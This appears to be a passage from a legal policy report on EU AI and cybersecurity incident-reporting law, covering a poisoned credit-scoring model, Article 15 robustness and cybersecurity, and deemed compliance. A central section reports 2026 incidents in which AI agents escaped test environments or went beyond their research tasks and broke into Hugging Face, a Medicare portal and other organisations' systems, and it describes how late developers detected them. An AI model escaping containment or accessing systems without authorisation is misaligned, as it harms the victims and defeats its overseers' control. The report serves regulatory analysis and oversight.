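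Some months later the bank sees an odd cluster of defaults. At this point it has bad loans and no evidence of an attack, and probably no duty to report anything. The supplier then discovers the intrusion in its own records at nine on a Monday morning and tells the bank at eleven.

The supplier still has the original weights from training. The bank runs its past applications through both versions and finds that the scores differ only for applicants with that purpose and postcode. This takes an afternoon if the bank has kept the forms. If it deleted them after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, it may be unable to check the earliest fraudulent loans, because a careful fraudster delays discovery by paying the first few instalments. Companies also discovered some of the 2026 agent incidents late, which is another reason to consider six months too short for many systems.

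At three in the afternoon the bank classifies the incident as major. Under DORA's detailed rules, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access to the bank's systems that may cause data losses, or passes two of several thresholds, such as the number of customers affected or costs above €100,000. The intruders never entered the bank's network, so the bank would probably rely on the thresholds.

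| Deadline | Report |
|---|---|
| Monday, 19:00 | Bank's first DORA report to its financial supervisor |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Supplier's CRA early warning to the CSIRT and ENISA |
| Thursday, 09:00 | Supplier's fuller CRA notification to the same bodies |
| Thursday, 11:00 | Bank's GDPR report to the data protection authority, if this counts as a breach of personal data |
| Thursday, 19:00 | Bank's second DORA report, if it sent the first at the deadline |
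| Tuesday, 15 days after discovery | Supplier's AI Act report to the market surveillance authority, if this counts as a serious incident |
| About a month after the Thursday reports | Final reports under the CRA and DORA |

Three of these deadlines are 72-hour limits. One runs from the supplier's discovery, one from the bank's discovery and one from the bank's first report. If the supplier also manages computer systems for its customers, NIS2 may impose another set of deadlines. Conventus Law describes the EU's parallel channels as having "similar but not identical" information requirements, timelines and templates. For part of the week, staff will have to fill in different forms about the altered model instead of removing it.

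If intruders alter a model's weights, the security team should save a copy of the altered file before restoring the clean version. Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act forbids a provider to investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later study of the causes before it has informed the authorities. Security teams tend to want to restore the clean weights immediately, which is right for the customers, but overwriting the altered file would destroy the best evidence of what the intruders did.

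### Duplicates and gaps

Both conditions in the bank's timetable are hard to settle. A swapped weights file contains no customer records, so the bank could argue that no personal data was breached. A data protection authority might answer that the attack corrupted people's credit scores, which are personal data.

Whether the AI Act requires a report may depend on which way the scores moved. In the example, the altered model approved bad loans and the bank bore most of the loss, which might qualify as serious harm to property if the sums were large enough. If the intruders had used the same technical attack to make the model reject applicants from districts with many members of one ethnic group, the result would much more clearly have breached laws that protect fundamental rights.

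To reduce duplicate reports, Article 73(9) of the AI Act requires the provider of a stand-alone high-risk system to report only breaches of fundamental rights if the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. If the supplier's CRA reports count as equivalent, it would not need to tell the market surveillance authority about the fraudulent loans, but it would still have to report the discrimination. This division is reasonable because a CSIRT has no particular expertise in discrimination, but it means the AI authority may never learn of an attack on a model it supervises.

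Lawyers still have to settle what "equivalent" means. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* reports that the Commission's September 2025 draft addresses the overlap with other EU laws and includes a reporting template. Under the other simplification, meeting the CRA's cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's. This concerns how companies build and certify products and does not remove any of the incident reports they must file.

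The CRA may not apply to the supplier if the bank uses the scoring system as an online service. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, treats recruitment software on a cloud platform as a product under the act, but the act's recitals leave many pure cloud services to NIS2. A supplier that is too small for NIS2, or in a sector it doesn't cover, might then not have to make any cybersecurity report. The bank would still have to report under DORA, but it would depend on its contract with the supplier to find out what had happened.

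The largest gap is in reporting failures that involve no attacker, such as the scoring model that learned to turn down people from certain districts. That case meets none of the triggers in the CRA, NIS2 or DORA, so they are unlikely to require a report. Article 73 is the only rule in the timetable that clearly covers it, and may not apply to a model already on the market, even after 2027. The GDPR gives people rights over automated decisions, but its reporting duty covers only security breaches.

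### The proposal for a single reporting point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single place to file many of these reports, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, ENISA would run a platform for notifications under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the CRA and other laws. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, asked in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) for the platform to cover the AI Act too, and for one template and a common 72-hour deadline.

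National governments objected to handing the task to ENISA. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden proposed in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* that ENISA run only an information site and that member states continue to receive the reports directly. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* gives the opponents' reasons as complexity, the security of information systems and national security. The concern about information systems has some force, because a database of unpatched flaws and recent break-ins across the EU would attract attackers.

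On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, adopted a position that largely gave them what they wanted. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would have its own entry point and that there would also be an EU-level information point. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* adds that the Council wants more uniform rules for notifications, including cross-border ones.

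This is not yet law. The Council can't begin negotiations until the European Parliament agrees its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, an article by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December that a dispute within the largest party group had paused Parliament's work. For now, companies must keep using the existing channels.

Under the Council's version, a supplier in one country and a bank in another would still report through two national entry points. The Commission's platform would have spared them from entering the same facts repeatedly. But each law would have kept its own definition, so they would still have had to decide whether the altered weights were a severe incident, a major incident, a personal data breach or a serious incident.

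## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. No outside attacker directed the agents, and nobody at the companies is known to have told them to break in. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

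### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. It had weakened the models' usual refusals and confined them to an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) says that the models escaped this environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test answers.

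Activity leading up to the breach began in May and the main attack began on 8 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the first action that Hugging Face could recover at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. That was still the evening of 8 July in California, so the two accounts probably agree. The agents entered Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July.

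Hugging Face found the intruder without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that a group of related alerts exposed the break-in. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with commercial models. These blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to a model with downloadable weights and ran it on their own servers, and the company's AI agents worked out the sequence of events in hours instead of days.

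The log recorded what the intruder did, but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face had already reported the breach to law enforcement when it announced it on 16 July, but still did not know which model was responsible.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company first became suspicious on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion and three days after Hugging Face's public announcement. OpenAI linked the activity to the breach on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public on 21 July. Its announcement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which could leave the impression that OpenAI detected its agents during the intrusion. But people familiar with the investigation said in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. The dates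 in OpenAI's report support the first of these two claims.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach happened earlier but became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister released to Australia's parliament in November. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes the task as internet-based research, so OpenAI meant this agent to be online, and it had not escaped from anything.

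OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. The agency's security staff saw the message about a day and a half later, during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the notice reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the e-mail.

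| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI notices | 19 July, 8 days later | By 12 August, up to 54 days later |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July, 1 day after noticing | 10 September, at least 29 days after noticing |
| Victim learns of the break-in | By 13 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's e-mail |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

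Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. OpenAI's e-mail reported a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, much as an outside researcher might. It also said that an OpenAI model had read program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. Because OpenAI used the channel for reporting flaws, news of a break-in joined a queue of tips that staff had not yet checked. The government was slow too, and its internal handling took up most of the two weeks between the e-mail and the announcement.

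In its e-mail, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or patient records. Albanese also said that at that stage nobody believed it had, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI evidently had records of the Medicare run, since it found the breach by reviewing them, but no person or program raised the alarm at the time. Fortune reports that OpenAI now watches its agents' tools, actions and written reasoning more closely. A production audit can establish what happened in June, but to stop an agent, a company has to monitor it while it runs.

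### Other developers and other targets

Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google explained that the model had treated the credentials it guessed as within the scope of the test.

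Soares also describes an earlier OpenAI incident, in May, in which models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report required by the AI Act.

It is unclear how common such behaviour is. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents, which presumably include many minor ones. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, though its models had also got into four accounts on other services. It learned of the Medicare breach later, in August.

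### Who claimed authority in the United States and Australia

Dempsey recounts that 15 US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, within two weeks of its announcement. They asked the company to preserve its records and suggested that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. California's attorney general issued another on 30 September, as part of an investigation that by then covered several incidents.

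Consumer protection laws are a quick way to get documents, but they don't fit this case well because they mainly cover how a company treats its customers, and Hugging Face was a bystander. A state would probably have to show that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety practices, or that Hugging Face's users had been harmed. Dempsey also lists the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, among the investigators.

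He also points to a congressional investigation and a House bill. Congress doesn't need a specific statute to investigate, because the courts treat inquiry as part of its power to legislate. It can demand answers from OpenAI, but it would have to pass a law to change what the company must do.

Three states already have laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the laws of California, New York and Illinois may not have covered the Hugging Face breach. All three define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The remaining category requires all of the following:

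- the model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour;
- the manner of it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is unclear whether they deceived anyone or just used every means available. The test was meant to provoke cyberattacks, though not on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because stolen test answers are a long way from mass injury. Arnold and Llerena object that a company would have to settle such questions before reporting, even though reports are meant to help answer them. Their criticism is sound, because a company in doubt can wait.

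In Australia, the cybersecurity authorities were involved before anyone in government knew of the Medicare breach. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency that includes the Cyber Security Centre, issued a public notice about Hugging Face on 24 July. After the Medicare disclosure, Albanese ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. A prosecution could be brought under ordinary criminal law. The government also set up a taskforce and hopes to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), British ministers also plan legislation, and the government has asked its cybersecurity centre and its AI Security Institute to work together on containing such incidents.

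### The European Commission's inquiry

The Commission relies on the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU.

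On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month, though the decision could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

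The OpenAI breaches described here all took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The duties had applied for a year by then, but OpenAI could still dispute a fine for what happened in July.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it is on the market or in service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

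On a plain reading, these provisions favour the companies. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the act product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a product, but an internal prototype has no buyers, so there is nothing to withdraw. The exemption also has a sensible purpose. Developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and they might test less thoroughly if every test created legal duties.

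The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that developers' duties apply over a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. It has in effect already applied this view to a model under test, by treating a report on the May incident as mandatory. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. Some academic work also supports a wide reading. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering models that a company uses only internally, and tests them against the exemptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope.

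The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data about it. The escape fits this definition poorly because OpenAI had planned a closed test, even though Hugging Face's servers were real. An agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal would fit better, because OpenAI had deliberately put that agent to work on the open internet. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which deals with medical AI, finds that the boundary between laboratory and real-world testing also blurs when developers add live data to a simulation.

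The answer may differ between the two models OpenAI named. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, with restricted early access. If any early users were customers in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market and that the exemption for testing before that point no longer applied. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, so it would be strange if a test of a marketed model fell outside the act.

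The Commission would find it much harder to bring a case over the prototype. On 21 July OpenAI called it a "pre-release model", but a week later described it as a research prototype never intended for release. The second description fits the research exemption better, though the Commission could question whether a commercial developer's prototype is ever solely for research. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that the prototype had the "broadest confirmed role" in the breach. The Commission's strongest legal argument therefore concerns the model that apparently did less of the damage. It might do better to build its case on how OpenAI, as a company with other models on the EU market, assessed and controlled the risks of its testing.

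Winning that argument would not necessarily prevent another breach. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. OpenAI has in fact deactivated the prototype. Pandit suggests that regulators state what they can require companies to do, such as restrict a model's internet access until they have fixed the problem.

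### Computer crime, negligence and personal data

The research exemption does not give anyone permission to break into computers. Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with other EU law. A 2013 EU directive obliges member states to criminalise accessing an information system intentionally and without right, and the US and Australia have comparable offences.

The difficulty with prosecution is intent. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, for example, applies only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face or the Medicare portal as a target, and a model can't be a defendant. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

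A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI's staff told the models to attack computers after weakening their refusals. That may show that the staff risked unauthorised access, but risking it is usually not the same as intending it. What the staff knew about the May incident before they ran the July test would matter. A developer that runs a similar test now can hardly call a breakout unforeseeable.

A civil claim for negligence would avoid the question of intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and fell short of reasonable practice. On the second point, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue in *EFF to Lawmakers* that long-established measures such as stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented the breach or reduced the damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is less useful to Hugging Face because it compensates only individuals. Gori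 notes that the directive also allows a manufacturer to argue that it lost control of a product against its will, which leaves unclear how much the manufacturer must have done to keep control.

Data protection law applies only to personal data, but it can apply without an attacker or intent. If an agent copied customers' records, the victim might have to report a breach, and the developer would need a legal ground for holding the data even if it never wanted it. Investigators in Australia found no sign that the agent had accessed personal data. Hugging Face's July notice confirmed access only to internal datasets and credentials, while the company checked whether customers' data was affected. A data protection authority may therefore have little to act on in either case.

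### An intruder without an attacker

This was an ordinary security incident for Hugging Face, in which an intruder took confidential data, but for OpenAI it was a test that went wrong. Cybersecurity laws generally require the organisation that suffers a break-in to report it. Hugging Face could report promptly but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI could have worked that out from its own records, but it had suffered no attack from outside.

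The breach does not match the usual attacks on AI systems either. Nobody had poisoned the models' training data or hidden instructions in a document, as an attacker using EchoLeak would have done. It also differs from the bank's biased scoring model, which harms people without breaking into anything. A cybersecurity agency can help the victim remove the agent and repair its systems. Services Australia did this for its portal with its own security team, but it had no way to inspect the model that had broken in. To make the next breach less likely, an inspector would have to examine the developer's test environment and its monitoring, which is familiar work for a security specialist. The inspector would also have to find out how readily the model tries to get information it has no right to, which means testing a model the developer may never release.

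## The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act makes cybersecurity one of several requirements for high-risk AI systems. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets cybersecurity requirements for software and connected devices in general. A credit-scoring program that a software company sells to banks falls under both. EU lawmakers have tried to spare such companies from proving the same thing twice or answering to two authorities. These arrangements cover only deliberate attacks, while accidental failures remain a matter for the AI Act. Their scope therefore depends on how the AI Act distinguishes attacks from accidental failures.

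### One road sign, two requirements

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses how the article distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity. Robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (Article 15(4)), while cybersecurity concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change what the system does by exploiting its vulnerabilities (Article 15(5)).

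Suppose a motorway operator uses cameras to read temporary speed limits at roadworks, and software sets the overhead signs to match. Article 15 of the AI Act would probably apply, because the Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the management of road traffic. If somebody sprays a name across a 50 sign and the classifier reads it as 80, that is a robustness failure, because the vandal wasn't trying to fool the classifier. It is a cybersecurity failure if somebody uses a computer to work out which small sticker will make the classifier read 50 as 80, and puts one on a sign, although drivers see the same wrong limit.

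Testing a sign classifier against graffiti is different from testing it against stickers designed to fool it. Suppose one marking in 10,000 would fool the classifier. If vandals mark 1,000 signs at random, the chance that at least one marking fools it is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. An attacker can search for such a marking in advance and put it on every sign. An engineer therefore needs a representative sample of dirty and damaged signs to test for graffiti, but has to search for the worst case to test for stickers, because a classifier that copes well with graffiti may still fail on a sticker.

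The distinction between robustness and security problems is less useful for repairs. The operator could catch both by comparing each camera reading with its own record of the speed limit at that spot. After a single misreading, the operator may also not know who marked the sign or why, so it may be unable to tell which kind of problem it has. A football fan's sticker would be a robustness problem even if it looked exactly like the attacker's.

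The same distinction applies to the bank's loan forms. An honest typing error is a matter of robustness. Figures that an applicant has doctored probably fall under cybersecurity, even though the applicant is allowed to use the form and so is not an intruder in the usual sense. Article 15(5) lists inputs designed to make a model err among the attacks that providers must address.

### How the two requirements differ

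| | Graffiti: Article 15(4) | Sticker: Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | Resilient, with solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" |
| Type of measure | Technical and organisational | Technical |
| Examples in the article | Backup systems, fail-safe plans, control of feedback loops | Measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality |
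| Can compliance with the CRA count instead? | No | Yes, under conditions |

Nolte and colleagues conclude from the wording that the robustness requirement is slightly stricter. They suggest this may be because a provider has more control over accidents than over attackers. That is plausible for faults inside the system, but the motorway operator has no more control over vandals than over saboteurs. The difference may be small in practice, since other articles of the AI Act accept some remaining risk in both cases.

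Article 15(5) oddly omits organisational measures, although the GDPR and NIS2 require both technical and organisational measures for security. Deciding who may edit a model's training examples is an organisational measure and one of the better protections against poisoning. Article 26 gives deployers organisational duties, but they seldom control how the provider trained the model.

The split can also complicate certification. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cyber threats to include accidents, and Article 42(2) of the AI Act accepts certificates issued under it as evidence of cybersecurity, as far as they cover the requirements. A certifier could therefore treat the graffiti as a cybersecurity matter while the AI authority treated it as a robustness matter. Nolte and colleagues trace the split to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. The ethics guidelines and white paper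 that preceded it had both placed resistance to attack under robustness. A differently drafted law could therefore put graffiti and stickers in the same category.

Article 15(5) also refers to "AI-specific vulnerabilities" without defining them. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a weakness as AI-specific if it would disappear when the developer replaced the model with rules written by people. In EchoLeak, only a language model would have followed the instructions in the stranger's e-mail, so that weakness was specific to AI. The faulty link filter would have been a flaw in any program. A supervisor could use this test to decide which parts of an incident need a machine learning specialist.

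Part of the robustness requirement concerns feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. The bank's biased scoring model could create such a loop. If the bank keeps retraining the model on the loans it granted, it never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the model's bias can grow stronger. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce this risk in systems that keep learning after release. It does not mention loops in models that stay fixed, although Nolte and colleagues think the accuracy requirement may cover those.

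### How much robustness is enough

Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single threshold could not work for all systems, because robustness depends on what has to stay stable and what might disturb it. The paper compares two studies of similar neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers attacked a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, using six methods at three strengths each. In the other, developers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it coped with a different population. Both studies measured the fall in the same score, but a good result against one kind of disturbance would be little evidence of robustness to the other.

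Tamponi and colleagues, like most machine learning researchers, treat resistance to attacks and resistance to natural changes as two kinds of robustness. An engineer who followed them would put the graffiti and the sticker in one test report, but a lawyer who followed Nolte and colleagues would have to split it, because complying with the CRA can cover only the part about the sticker.

Providers can also make their systems look better by choosing a favorable metric. In the lending experiment, the retrained model was slightly more accurate overall but caught fewer ordinary defaults, so a bank that reported only accuracy would appear to have improved the model. Nolte and colleagues therefore want official guidance on which metric to use, especially when providers also use it to assess robustness.

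The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The request lists cybersecurity and robustness as separate items and originally set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In late 2025, Tamponi and colleagues reported that the standards bodies expected to finish in early 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) later gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the high-risk standards. Until the cybersecurity standard is final and the Commission has published a reference to it, a provider has to work out for itself what Article 15(5) requires, and the authority may disagree with its interpretation.

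Even finished standards may not settle the hardest judgement, which is whether a system is good enough to sell. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the accuracy standard gives metrics and methods but no minimum level of accuracy. Tamponi and colleagues expect the robustness standards to be too general as well, and too focused on neural networks. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests that providers can expand. The collection would keep up with new attacks better than a fixed document, although developers could also train their systems on the tests.

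Article 15 fits agents less well than classifiers. A classifier reading a speed limit has a correct answer to reach, but there may be no single correct way for an agent to research medical spending. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the article's most suitable measure for agents, but they criticise its focus on technical faults and remedies such as backup systems. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was pursuing its task in a way nobody had authorised, which is not a technical fault in that sense.

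### Whether language models can satisfy security law

Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, argues more broadly that when companies use language models to write or run security systems, the models cannot satisfy the CRA, NIS2 or Article 15 of the AI Act. Security engineers are supposed to understand every component of a system, but outsiders usually can't see a model's training data and can't fully interpret its weights. The models also make mistakes, and Ludvigsen argues that even 99% accuracy would be too low for a system that handles thousands of queries a second. At 1,000 queries a second, that accuracy would mean ten wrong answers every second.

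Part of this argument is out of date, though the objection about opacity has held up better. Ludvigsen bases the claim that language models can write only simple code on studies of GitHub's Copilot from 2022 and 2023, and calls their use in live security systems theoretical. By July 2026, Hugging Face was using a language model to sort its security alerts, which is how it caught OpenAI's agents.

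The laws do not require perfect components, however. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of security. Ludvigsen considers this weaker than the "state of the art" standard in NIS2, but Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 8 of the AI Act requires providers to take the state of the art into account.

The CRA is a more serious obstacle, because it requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is well known, and the NCSC doubts that anyone can ever fully prevent it. On a strict reading, the rule could ban EU sales of almost any product in which a language model reads untrusted text. But the requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, so an authority would more likely ask what injected text could make the whole product do. That reading would favour designs such as CaMeL, which limit the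 damage from a successful injection.

### How deemed compliance works

Under a deemed-compliance rule, meeting one law's requirements counts as meeting another's. *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (European Union, 2024) is the CRA's rule for products that also fall under the AI Act. The supplier of the bank's scoring program would have to go through these steps:

1. Establish that both laws apply. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, and a program sold to banks is a product under the CRA. Makers of cars and medical devices can't use this route, because the CRA leaves those products to other EU rules.

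2. Make the product meet Part I of the CRA's Annex I, which includes secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access.

3. Set up processes that meet Part II of the same annex. These include finding and fixing vulnerabilities, keeping a list of software components and supplying security updates.

4. Demonstrate, in the declaration of conformity under the CRA, the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The declaration is the document in which a manufacturer takes legal responsibility for meeting the rules.

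Without the last step, a supplier could secure the program's login page, ignore the risk of poisoned loan records and still claim to have met Article 15. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding as an article is, adds that the supplier's risk assessment should cover data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Deemed compliance therefore saves the supplier a second set of paperwork, but the supplier should still have to do most of the security work. Whether it does in practice will depend on how much evidence authorities expect in support of the declaration.

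Article 12 expressly leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements in place. The supplier still has to show that the model ranks borrowers well and copes with typing errors, and to meet the AI Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. For the motorway system, the CRA declaration could cover the sticker but not the graffiti, even if the same tests produced the evidence for both.

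Article 43 of the AI Act normally sets the procedure for checking all this. For most uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring, the procedure is internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. The bank may therefore buy a program that nobody outside the supplier has tested for resistance to attack. If the AI Act requires an outside assessor, that body may also check the CRA's requirements, provided the authorities have confirmed it is competent to do so.

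Products that the CRA lists as important or critical are an exception. When the AI Act would let the provider of such a product check its own compliance, the CRA's procedures, which often involve an outside body, can apply to the cybersecurity part. Network management software is listed as important, so the exception might cover an AI system that runs an electricity supplier's network. This keeps the stricter check for products that other systems rely on for their security. But a scoring model that decides hundreds of thousands of loans is not on the list, however much harm a successful attack on it could do.

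### What the July 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added deemed compliance to the AI Act as Article 42(3). The rule was already in the CRA and in *Recital 77* of the AI Act, so the amendment did not create a new exemption. Recital 19 of the amending regulation gives better visibility as the reason and adds that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same. Readers of Article 42(3) still have to follow its reference to the CRA to learn that the declaration must demonstrate the level of protection in Article 15 of the AI Act.

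Article 15 shares the delayed dates of the other high-risk requirements: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The CRA's deemed-compliance rule applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Union's *Art. 12 CRA*, in an online edition of the act. A supplier that launches a credit-scoring program in the nine days between 2 December and that date may have to prove the program's cybersecurity directly under the AI Act. For AI in a product such as a connected lift, the CRA will apply almost eight months before Article 15 does.

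The exemption for systems already on the market could matter for much longer than nine days. According to the regulation's recitals, the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of its scoring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2030 without meeting Article 15. EU product law usually applies to each copy separately, so the later copies would probably still have to meet the CRA. The supplier would then have a legal duty to protect the program against attackers but none under Article 15 to make it robust against ordinary errors.

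The AI Act already left the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle law, so if the road-sign classifier were inside a car, the vehicle authority would deal with both the graffiti and the sticker. The amendments treat machinery the same way. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules that apply by August 2028. It must also specify, by August 2027, where other product laws protect people well enough to limit the AI Act's requirements, including those in Article 15.

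### Who supervises a product under both laws

A market surveillance authority checks products on the EU market and can order their correction or withdrawal. Under *Article 52 Market surveillance and control of products with digital elements* (European Union, 2024), each member state chooses one or more such authorities for the CRA and may choose its cybersecurity agency. But if the product is a high-risk AI system, the authority responsible under the AI Act also enforces the CRA. The same authority therefore supervises both the scoring program's login page and its model.

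That authority has to cooperate "as appropriate" with the country's CRA authority and pass on any findings relevant to it. When it supervises the CRA's reporting duties, it must also cooperate with ENISA and the national incident response teams (CSIRTs). Article 52 allows market surveillance authorities to ask these bodies for technical advice or, during an investigation, for an analysis of the product. However, it sets no deadline and does not require the bodies to employ anyone who can test a model. Member states must give the authorities enough staff with cybersecurity skills, but the article specifies no number.

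A product's risk category can therefore determine who inspects its security. Suppose the supplier also sells banks a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. The chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk, so the country's ordinary CRA authority would supervise it. The supplier classifies the product first, which can be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Two authorities could each believe that the other is responsible for a product, and they might not discover the mistake until something goes wrong.

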